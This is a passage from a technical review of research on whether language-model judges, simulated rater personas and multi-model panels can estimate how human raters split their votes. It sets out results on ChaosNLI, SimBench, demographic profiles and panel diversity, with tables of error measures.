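where error is the total variation distance from the human answers, and the denominator is the average over the dataset. An exact forecast scores 100 and an even split scores about zero. If people divide 80/20, an even split is off by 0.30 and a forecast of 70/30 by 0.10, so the forecast scores 67 if 0.30 is also the dataset's average.

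The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. More reasoning made almost no difference, moving scores by less than 1.5 points, up for two models and down for two. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing low and high reasoning effort in o4-mini, turning on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asking GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 for a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5 and DeepSeek-V3 32.9, so R1 again shows no sign of harm from its training. However, most of the questions concern people's own opinions and choices, not their ratings of a text.

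SimBench contains evidence that tuning a model into a chatbot can hurt its estimates on divisive questions. Across 13 pairs of models, the tuned version beat the base version by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but the advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which for two options means a split of roughly 76/24. Part of this pattern may come from the way Hu and colleagues measured the estimates, since they used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones. A base model that spreads its probability evenly will also score well on divided questions, even if it has no information about them.

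#### Reasoning and token probabilities

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got a more favorable result on ChaosNLI. They read the label probabilities of seven open reasoning models before and after the models reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human votes in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, including some where it made the top answer less accurate. On the MNLI items, for example, the JS measure for gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.095 to 0.077. The size of these gains may depend on how the researchers turned logits into probabilities, because their main results don't use the ordinary softmax.

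Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variance in accuracy, but the model that received it accounted for 83% of the variance in distance from the human votes. They conclude that the reasoning determines which label gets the highest probability, while the model's existing tendencies mostly determine how probability is spread across the labels. A check with softmax supported this conclusion.

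This analysis compares reasoning texts with each other, so it can't measure what reasoning contributes overall. If reasoning from all seven models had helped equally, the choice of text would explain none of the variance, even though every text had helped.

#### Averaging answers or picking the best-reasoned one

Extra computation can also produce several answers instead of one long one. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to generate ten forecasts of the rating distribution for each item. They either averaged the ten forecasts or kept the one whose reasoning scored best when the same model graded every step. The table gives the distance from the human ratings, in scale steps for the first two tasks and as Manhattan distance for the others. The baseline always predicts the average distribution in the dataset.

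| Task | Baseline | One forecast | Average of ten | Best-reasoned of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase, scale of −5 to 5 | 2.89 | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Entailment (VariErr NLI) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Averaging the forecasts helped on every task. Some gain was guaranteed, because with these distances an averaged forecast can never be further from the votes than the individual forecasts are on average. Selecting forecasts by reasoning quality did no better than taking a single forecast. Choosing the closest of the ten with hindsight would have roughly halved most of the errors, so better forecasts were available, though some were probably close to the votes by luck. Grading reasoning step by step comes from mathematics, where a faulty step usually makes the answer wrong,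 but a vote forecast can have no faulty steps and still give a minority view too little weight.

Ruiz and colleagues also found that the ten forecasts varied more on items where the model's error was larger, so developers could use that variation as a hint about which forecasts to distrust. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives gave a small but statistically significant improvement.

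#### Results from 2026

Newer evidence is mixed and comes mostly from simulated survey respondents. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 survey about buying instant noodles in Korea, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The study tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no reasoning, free reasoning and structured reasoning. The match with the human distributions got steadily worse as the study asked for more explicit reasoning.

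In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reasoning raised the correlation between simulated and real individuals' answers by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, with no clear change for Ministral 3. For Gemma 4, it also raised the ratio of simulated to human variance from 0.83 to 0.93. Each prediction took 3 to 21 times as much computing time with reasoning. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports no consistent benefit from reasoning for two Qwen 3 models, and some harm on a German election survey.

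None of these studies repeats Ni and colleagues' comparison on text ratings with 2026 models. The best-supported finding is that longer reasoning does not reliably improve estimates of how human votes split. The evidence for the stronger claim, that training on verifiable answers makes these estimates worse, comes mainly from distilled models and from items selected for disagreement.

### Larger models

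Ni and colleagues correlated performance with the logarithm of parameter count for each combination of dataset, prompt and kind of reasoning. Larger models did better in most cases, but the pattern was weaker for predicting disagreement than majority labels.

| Measure | Settings in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
| Majority label, random items | 87% |
| Variance correlation, random items | 73% |
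| Distributional error, random items | 70% |
| Distributional error, contested items | 57% |

Each correlation uses only five models from three families, so a difference between families can look like an effect of size. On hate speech, without reasoning or examples, the 8B model was off by 29 points, the 32B model by 16 and the 671B model by 25. For negative emotions, larger models did worse in most settings.

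SimBench covers more models, and size seems to help more there. Within a model family, each doubling of the parameter count added roughly the same number of points. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28 with 72 billion. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Broad knowledge may help a model predict what people think about many subjects.

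A newer or more capable model can still predict human answers less accurately on a particular task. When Moon and colleagues asked which noodle brand people would choose, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's predictions had a JS divergence of 0.014 from the human choices, and GPT-5.2's had 0.075. A baseline that predicted the overall human distribution regardless of the promotion on offer had 0.074. For the number of packets bought, the baseline beat every model, and the best model was more than twice as far from the human answers as the baseline was. Developers should therefore test a few models on their own ratings before paying for the largest, and compare them with the dataset average.

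### Worked examples

Ni and colleagues put five rated items in the prompt, each with the share of raters who had chosen the label. In the hate-speech prompt, the five posts had shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Overall, the examples did slightly more harm than good, reducing the error in 41% of comparisons on random items and 37% on contested ones, although such examples could show the judge how strictly raters apply a guideline.

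The effect of examples depended heavily on the task. For hate speech, examples reduced the error on random items in 80% of comparisons. For chatbot preferences from HelpSteer2, they never reduced it in 15 comparisons, on either random or contested items, and for ambiguous emotions they did so only 13% of the time. Ni and colleagues could not explain the difference. They chose one set of examples per dataset, so the results may reflect those particular examples as much as the effect of examples in general. A developer could roughly check whether a given set helps by testing it on ten or twenty items with known votes.

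### Explanations from a few raters

Besides examples from other items, a judge can be given raters' explanations of their votes on the item being judged, which may include reasons it had not considered. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 341 sentence pairs, each with 100 votes in ChaosNLI and four expert labels with explanations in VariErr NLI.

The researchers added the experts' explanations to the prompt as comments, with or without the words "so I choose" and the label. They then read the token probabilities for the three labels, because the models had struggled to state a distribution directly in early trials. To reduce order effects, they averaged over all six orders of the answer options. They gave the model the four comments either together, in every possible order, or one at a time, and averaged the results.

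Without explanations, Mixtral's estimates had a total variation distance of 0.340 from the 100 votes, barely better than an even split (0.350). Adding the experts' explanations and labels, one at a time, reduced the distance to 0.239. Llama 3 70B improved less, from 0.284 to 0.266 with all four explanations and labels together. Explanations without labels only reduced its distance to 0.281, so most of its gain came from learning how the experts had voted. The four experts' votes alone, used as a forecast, had a distance of 0.296.

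#### Explanations that a model writes

Explanations cost more to collect than labels, so in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) had the model write them. It listed possible reasons for each label, and the researchers selected some for the prompt. In the label-free version, they used one explanation for each of the three labels. In the label-guided version, they used one explanation for each expert vote, so a label with three votes got three explanations.

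| Information in the prompt | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair only | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Experts' labels and explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Model's explanations, one per label | 0.310 | 0.275 |
| Experts' labels, model's explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |

These figures are again total variation distances from the 100 votes. Model-written explanations worked as well as the experts' as long as real votes guided the selection. Without those votes, Llama 3 did worse than with no explanations, perhaps because one argument for each label suggests an even split.

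The content of the explanations also mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with explanations of the same label from unrelated sentence pairs, the predictions got worse and drifted toward the center. But when an annotator checked 1,581 model-written explanations, the rejected ones were at least as useful as the accepted ones, perhaps because they were more varied. The differences were small and depended on one person's judgment.

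#### Did closer predictions make better training data?

Predicted splits that are closer to the human votes do not always train a better classifier. Both studies used the predicted splits to train the small classifiers BERT and RoBERTa, then tested them on other ChaosNLI items. In the 2024 test with expert explanations given one at a time, Mixtral's splits were closer to the human votes than Llama 3's (0.239 against 0.273, where lower is closer). But RoBERTa scored an F1 of 0.565 after training on Mixtral's splits, compared with 0.620 for Llama 3's and 0.650 for real ChaosNLI votes.

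Chen and colleagues explain this with distance correlation. For every pair of items, they compared the distance between the two predicted splits with the distance between the two human splits. The measure is high if items that differ in their human votes also differ in the predictions, even when all the predictions are too close to an even split. Llama 3 scored 0.81 and Mixtral 0.72. Predicting an even split for every item scores zero, although its KL divergence from the votes can be fairly low.

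However, the F1 score covers only the most likely label. KL divergence compares the whole predicted split with the votes, and on this measure the two versions of RoBERTa were much closer, at 0.091 when trained on Llama 3's splits and 0.098 when trained on Mixtral's. Llama 3's splits were therefore clearly better for training a classifier to pick the majority label, but only slightly better for training it to predict the distribution of votes.

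In the follow-up, model-written explanations with real labels again came close to human ones. RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.626 with Llama 3's explanations and 0.616 with the experts'. In the GPT-4o comparison, it was 0.598 with the model's explanations and 0.617 with the experts'. When the researchers guided Llama 3's explanations with the five ordinary crowd labels from MNLI, the score rose to 0.645, close to the result with real ChaosNLI votes. The predicted splits, however, were slightly further from the human splits than with the experts' labels.

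All of this evidence comes from one task and from models that are now old. Using explanations this way also requires four or five real votes on every item. A developer could instead average those votes directly with the judge's forecast, and explanations would have to produce better estimates than that simpler method.

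## Can simulated raters vote in place of real ones?

A judge that states percentages has to estimate in one step how a group of different people would vote. In a simulation, the developer instead describes a hundred raters, has the judge vote once as each of them, and counts the votes.

### From descriptions to a vote count

The developer first decides which population's votes to predict, such as adults who use chatbots, and which groups make it up. The developer can then take descriptions of the simulated raters from real annotators' profiles, write them to match census figures, or have a model invent them. For the carpet pair, one description might be "You are 34, rent a flat and have never cleaned a carpet." The model is given this description with the question and both answers, and has to choose A or B. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) uses this procedure for election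 and survey questions, with one prompt and one multiple-choice answer per simulated person.

If simulated rater i has weight w_i, and v_i is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A, the estimate is

p̂(B) = Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i.

The weights correct for a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. If half of the population rents but only 30 of the 100 descriptions are of renters, each renter's vote gets a weight of 50/30 and every other vote gets 50/70. Some researchers replace the single vote for each description with the token probabilities or percentages that the judge gives, and average those.

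The idea of simulating raters comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short backstories based on respondents to an American election survey and compared its answers with the respondents' own. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". A literature review in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) lists their result as positive, but it also lists a negative result from a later study, which found that GPT-4 and two open models flattened people's identities.

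### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

Suppose half of the raters for the carpet pair are beginners at cleaning and half are experienced. Beginners like the nine-step answer, B, more than experienced raters do. Here are the shares who pick B and the results of two simulations.

| Group | Real votes | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Experienced cleaners | 50% | 70% | 20% |
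| Total, half beginners | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total, 90% beginners | 68% | 52% | 92% |

Both simulations get the total exactly right, but the first reverses the difference between the groups and the second greatly exaggerates it. These errors cancel only because the groups are the same size. If the developer reuses the simulated raters for an app whose users are mostly beginners, the totals are off by 16 and 24 points. An evaluator needs real votes from each group to detect these errors.

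### Three rating tasks, group by group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) made that comparison using 7,210 English texts that 971 annotators had rated on five-point scales. The annotators rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, and each text had about six ratings. They had also reported their gender, age, race and education, so the researchers could work out the distribution of each group's ratings for each text. The researchers dropped groups with too few annotators, including non-binary and Hispanic or Latino people.

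They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. Twelve were tuned to follow instructions and eleven were the base versions of those models. Each judge rated every text with no profile, with one trait ("you are White"), and with two traits. The researchers took the token probabilities for the five ratings as the judge's distribution and measured its Wasserstein distance from the group's ratings. They report this distance as a similarity score, but the figures below are converted back into steps on the five-point scale.

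Without a profile, the judges came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Tuned models were on average 0.19 steps further from Black annotators than from White ones. This is partly because fewer Black annotators rated each text, which makes their distributions noisier. When the researchers kept only one rating from each group per text, the gap shrank but remained in every tuned model.

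Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, though only slightly. Of the tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two about the same, so the average effect on them was close to zero. But profiles brought the judge closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, while moving it further from women, Asian and Black annotators, and people with graduate degrees.

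Profiles increased error most on offensiveness ratings. Telling a tuned judge to answer as a Black annotator moved its ratings 0.30 steps further from Black annotators' actual ratings. The increase was 0.14 steps for women and for Asian annotators, and 0.35 steps for Black women, so a more specific profile made the error larger. On politeness, profiles did not increase error for any of the minority groups. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

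The gains depended on the prompt's wording. In a second version, the judge itself stated the profile in a short interview ("I am White"). Profiles then made tuned models worse for all 16 groups, including the ones they had helped before, and the harm to Black annotators remained.

#### Do the profiles capture real differences?

Occhipinti and colleagues also compared how far each profile moved the judge's average rating with how far real ratings from the group it describes were from the average of all annotators. They conclude that prompting moves the judge toward a stereotype. But their test is fair only if the judge starts at the human average, and judges without a profile rated the emails' politeness at 38 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, while people rated it at 58.

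Comparing two profiles with each other largely avoids this problem, because any shift that both profiles cause cancels out. The table shows these differences for tuned models, calculated from the published figures and given in points on the same scale. The real difference comes first, then the simulated one.

| Task | Black minus White | Asian minus White | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 7.0 / 10.6 | 1.5 / 3.6 | −0.3 / 4.3 |
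| Politeness | 2.9 / −4.8 | −2.6 / −2.2 | −0.4 / −1.1 |
| Intimacy | 4.3 / 4.7 | −3.0 / 1.8 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

The offensiveness results support the charge of stereotyping. With the profiles, the judges exaggerated both racial differences and produced a gap between women and men that hardly exists in the real ratings. Results were mixed on the other two tasks. The judges matched the Black–White difference almost exactly for intimacy but reversed its direction for politeness.

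A profile can also improve the match for reasons unrelated to the group. Most profiles raised tuned judges' ratings. This improved the match on politeness, because the judges had been rating the emails too low. It worsened the match on offensiveness, where the correlation between the size of the increase and the change in match was −0.93. An evaluator who saw only the politeness results could wrongly conclude that the judge had learned something about each group.

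These results come from token probabilities, which predict human votes poorly in tuned models, as described in earlier sections. They do not show whether the same models would do as badly if asked what share of a group would choose each rating.

### What a description leaves out

In the carpet example, 70% of beginners and 50% of experienced cleaners pick B. Even with this 20-point gap, a rater's group accounts for only about 4% of the variance in individual votes. The other 96% is variation among people who fit the same description, so a simulation has to get it from something other than the description.

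Demographic traits seem to be similarly weak predictors of ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' ratings on five tasks, including the three above. For annotators who were not in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions almost not at all. For annotators who were in the training data, the traits helped, but mainly when nobody else shared the same combination. The model was apparently using the traits to identify the person, and an arbitrary ID number improved predictions more than the traits did.

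A simulated total goes wrong when the judge treats a weak trait as if it decides the vote. Weak traits alone don't cause this error, because a judge that gave an uninformative trait no weight would produce the same distribution with or without it.

In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated a comment attacking laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When the rater's profile specified only that she was a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and "very offensive" almost zero. Eight people are too few to establish how men and women differ, but the disagreement among the women shows that the profile lacked information relevant to their ratings.

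Losing variation within groups also exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose one group splits 55/45 and another 45/55, a difference of 10 points. If every simulated member votes with their group's majority, the difference grows to 100 points. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when models answered questions about the economy as members of American political, religious and income groups. Tuned models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while base models, whose answers varied more, understated them by about 30%.

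Simulated answers may vary too little partly because of how the prompt is worded. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to respond as a typical member of a country's population. On a scale where 1 is an even split, the real answers had an average entropy of 0.77, while the models' token probabilities had an entropy between 0.17 and 0.51. Taken literally, responding as a typical member means giving the group's most common answer, much as a judge would if asked for the majority label.

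Finally, all the votes come from one model. If its bias toward long answers inflates B's share regardless of the rater description, adding more simulated raters will not correct this, just as adding more runs does not. Votes from different models may share fewer errors, a possibility the next section examines.

### Do richer descriptions help?

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested whether describing people by more than a few traits improves simulated survey answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the descriptions from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. The researchers also tested descriptions that the model invented. For each demographic group, they had 30 simulated people each state percentages for the answer options, then averaged the results. By total variation distance, the longer descriptions beat a single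 line such as "You are Male" in only 5 of 35 comparisons.

One reason is that the model had to guess each person's demographics from their records and put many people in the wrong group. Results improved substantially when the researchers used the true demographics. Descriptions based on a person's answers to some of a survey's questions also predicted their remaining answers better as the number of known answers grew. As in BehaviorBench, a person's history seems to help if it is relevant to the question, but their shopping is little help in predicting their politics.

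#### A panel of invented users

*Beyond a Single Judge* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied richer descriptions to a rating task. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores screenshots of websites and apps that other models designed, playing the part of five invented users. The researchers select these users from a pool of 1,000 so that some are alike and others very different. Each user has a personality, an age, a job, and a set of earlier answers to questions about the qualities being rated. The judge must keep its ratings consistent with these answers, called the "evidence".

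The five users rate the screenshot from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usability and control. They then read each other's reasons and may change their ratings. The final score is a weighted average that favors users who have more expertise or resemble the interface's likely audience, but no user's weight can be more than twice another's.

On 7,000 screenshots, this score correlated at 0.92 with the average of five human ratings, compared with 0.72 for a single ordinary verdict. Averaging five differently worded prompts without invented users gave 0.79, so having more answers does not fully explain the gain. The correlation was 0.89 without the discussion and the weighting, and 0.81 when the researchers also removed the users' earlier answers.

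This is good evidence that the panel can predict an average rating, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the spread of its ratings with the spread among people. The human raters also seem to have agreed closely. The panel's root-mean-square error was 0.138 points, and even a perfect forecast of the population average would have had a larger error if individual raters' overall scores typically varied by more than about 0.31 points. The test therefore provides little evidence about designs that divide people.

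The discussion would be a drawback for anyone who wanted to know how raters split, because it reduced the standard deviation of the panel's ratings from 0.28 to 0.13, and 43% of the panels ended in complete agreement on the quality being rated. Wu and colleagues also report that technically skilled and unskilled users ranked the design models differently, especially on control. But both groups were simulated, and the researchers had no ratings from real people in those groups to compare them with.

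### Simulated votes or one direct estimate?

Simulating 100 raters takes 100 calls to the judge per item, or 100,000 for a thousand items. Asking the judge for the vote total takes one call per item, so the simulation would have to be clearly more accurate to justify the extra calls.

In the economic survey, Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both approaches on the same 59 questions. For the simulation, models answered in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of four options. For the direct estimate, the models stated the percentages. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, over the whole population and six groups. An even split scored 0.271.

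| Model | Simulated answers, base | Simulated answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Simulating raters with tuned models, which most developers would try first, did much worse than predicting an even split. Base models simulated people better, but only about as well as an even split. The best result in the table came from asking a tuned model for the percentages, which took a single call. Claude Opus 4.6 did better still, at 0.142, though the researchers did not test it as a simulator.

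The comparison is somewhat unfair to simulation. The prompts named only a group rather than describing individuals, and replies were matched to options imperfectly, which added error only to the simulated totals. But these problems affected base and tuned models alike, so they cannot explain why the tuned models were so much worse.

#### The evidence from rating tasks

None of the direct comparisons involves rating texts. The closest is from the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, where two teams took opposite approaches to the same four datasets. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a model ten earlier labels from each annotator, had it predict that person's next label, and added up the predictions. Ruiz and colleagues (see the previous section) had a model forecast the whole distribution ten times and averaged the forecasts. The table shows how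 much each approach reduced error compared with a simple baseline.

| Task | Summed predictions for each rater (GPT-4o) | Average of ten direct forecasts (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 32% | 20% |
| Paraphrase | 65% | 38% |
| Irony | 9% | 8% |
| Entailment | 36% | 26% |

The summed predictions scored better, but the teams used different models and slightly different baselines. More importantly, the models were given the histories of the people whose votes they had to predict. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the same four annotators labeled all the paraphrase items. One of them used the label 0 far more than the others did, and the models reproduced this pattern, which would not help them predict the votes of people whose histories they lack.

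Even with histories, the models often predicted unanimity where people disagreed. One post recalled when a few small coins could buy a day's food, and someone replied, "How old are you?" Most annotators found the reply ironic, although it is worded as a plain question.

The best evidence on direct estimates in a rating task comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked GPT models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the replies with the votes of at least 50 members of the group. For women, an estimate from a single call was about as accurate as the votes of three to five real women, which is useful for one call but still only a rough estimate of the group's view.

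Direct estimates are also less accurate for small groups. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the error grew as the group became narrower or rarer. Human guessers beat most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's views of a particular comment differ.

A developer who needs results by group can get them without simulating individuals. For the carpet pair, the judge could estimate B's share separately for beginners and experienced cleaners, and the developer could weight the two estimates by group size to get the overall share. This takes two calls instead of a hundred. The developer could then check each estimate against a small sample of real votes from that group, since errors in the two estimates could cancel out in the overall share.

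## How many human raters is a panel of different models worth?

Simulated raters drawn from one model share that model's errors. A panel instead uses several different models, each casting one vote. If six of ten models choose answer B for the carpet pair, the panel's estimate is 60%. But models tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, so this estimate is less reliable than one from ten people picked at random from the rater population.

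### What shared errors do to an average

Suppose that people split 60/40 on a large number of answer pairs, and that each voter picks the more popular answer 60% of the time. Counted as 1 or 0, a single vote has a variance v of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If k voters cast votes, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ across the pairs, then

variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The variance of the panel's average shrinks toward zero as the panel grows if the voters are independent (ρ = 0), but never falls below ρv if they are correlated. Dividing v by this variance gives the number of independent votes that would be equally precise, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ.

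| Voters | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.4 | Independent votes they are worth if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 49 points | 1.0 |
| 3 | 28 points | 38 points | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15 points | 33 points | 2.2 |
| 32 | 9 points | 32 points | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 31 points | 2.5 |

Even a panel of independent models could misestimate the human vote distribution. If 60% of human raters chose B but each model independently chose it 90% of the time, B's share of the vote in a large panel would settle near 90%, 30 points higher than in a large random sample of raters.

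### Thirty-two models on ChaosNLI

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues tested a panel of 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each model labeled 3,000 ChaosNLI items, once per item at temperature 0. The items were 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and 1,000 story items from αNLI.

For each item, they compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of 100 people who chose it. They then used the J/m formula to find how many randomly drawn human labels would give the same average squared error. The first two rows of the table are calculated from their published figures and describe models picked at random from the 32.

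| Panel | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Five models | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| All 32 models | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited, projected | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first five models. Doubling the panel to 64 would add at most 0.12 of a human label. This projection assumes the new models would resemble the old ones, so a carefully chosen panel or a very different kind of model might exceed this bound.

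The result was worse on 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. A panel of 32 models with a somewhat different membership was worth only 1.5 human labels on these comments.

The panel's errors mostly vary from item to item. Its average bias toward particular labels accounts for 11% of the squared error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and 0.1% on αNLI, so subtracting that bias would help little. On 38 MNLI items, all 32 models disagreed with the human majority. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. Some of this agreement may reflect hard items rather than flaws the models share.

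### Why a more diverse panel can be further off

Li and colleagues also measured how much the models differ in their errors. For each pair of models, they scored the similarity of their deviations from the human votes on a scale from −1 to 1. If q is the average of the squared similarities, the diversity of a panel of k models is k / (1 + (k − 1)q). They converted this into the number of random human labels that would be equally diverse, which was 4.2 for MNLI and 6.5 for each of the other two parts. By this measure, the panel looks equivalent to almost twice as many human labels as it does by distributional error.

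The two measures differ partly because squaring discards the sign. In one of the paper's examples, four models vote on four items on which people are evenly divided. Models 1 and 2 form one pair, and models 3 and 4 form another. The models in each pair always vote alike in a panel of twins and always vote against each other in a panel of opposites.

| Panel | Votes for B on each item | Diversity | Average squared error |
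|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Opposites | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both panels are equally diverse, but the opposites cancel each other's errors and reproduce the human split exactly.

Diversity can rise while the estimate gets worse. Among the twins, two of the six pairs of models have a similarity of 1 and the other four have 0, so the average similarity and the average squared similarity are both 0.33. If all six pairs had a similarity of 0.5 instead, the average square would fall to 0.25, which would raise diversity to 2.3. But the average similarity would rise to 0.5, and the error, which depends on that average, would grow from 0.25 to 0.31.

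A diverse panel may also contain models that are individually far from the human votes, which seems to matter most on αNLI. Among panels of the same size, the correlation between ranking by diversity and ranking by low distributional error was at least 0.96 on MNLI but only 0.22 to 0.42 on αNLI. Adjusting for how far the individual models were from the votes raised the αNLI correlation to at least 0.94.

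### Choosing the members

Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and of seven models on all four datasets. In each case, they found panels with higher majority-vote accuracy and more diversity than the panel of the most accurate individual models, and swapping at most two of its members was enough to produce one. The swaps that increased diversity most raised it by 25% to 56%, raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and increased the number of human labels the panel was worth by 11% to 33%.

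On SNLI, for example, the five most accurate models were worth 2.5 human labels, slightly less than five models picked at random. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro (ranked first) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth) with Claude Haiku 4.5 (30th) and DeepSeek V3.2 (last) raised this to 3.3. The weaker models made more mistakes but shared fewer of them with the rest of the panel.

However, the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items. The accuracy gains are one to eleven items out of 1,000, and with thousands of possible swaps, some will raise accuracy by luck. The improvements in distributional error are larger, but they too could shrink on new items. A developer should choose the members on one set of rated items and test the panel on another.

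Picking models from different companies is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Panels of nine models with at most one per company were hardly more diverse than random panels of nine.

### Panels that vote on the majority label

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same three parts of ChaosNLI. Kohli counted a vote as an error if it differed from the human majority label, then applied the formula for correlated votes. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The nine models were worth 2.4 votes on SNLI and 2.5 on αNLI.

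These figures resemble the human-label counts from the 32-model panel, but they measure something different because they don't reflect how many people chose each label. They also make the panel look worse than it is, because human raters' errors are correlated too. Random raters disagree with the majority mostly on contested items. When Kohli drew ten labels per item from the human votes, the ten were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The models' figures should therefore be compared with roughly four to six, not nine.

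Several obvious remedies failed. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the count to 1.9, as did having all nine models reason before answering. Weighting the models by accuracy, or estimating each model's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would achieve. On SNLI, the majority vote was right on 78% of items and the best single model on 84%, although finding the best model requires human labels.

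Stronger models can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. This fits the SNLI example, where weak models improved a strong panel. But the three frontier models alone had a more accurate majority vote than the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%. RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, so these results don't directly test how well a panel predicts vote shares.

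### Subjective ratings

Models may also agree with each other about qualities that people judge differently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of ratings.

| Quality | Two models | A model and a person | Two people |
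|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check, the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two qualities, which the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. A developer who saw only the agreement between models could not tell whether the models also agreed with people.

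Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the models' ratings and compared them with the average of two human raters. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation rose from 0.25 with one model to 0.38 with five, compared with 0.43 for the third human rater. For hallucinations, five models reached 0.41 and the third rater 0.44. For task quality, two models were enough to do better than the third rater.

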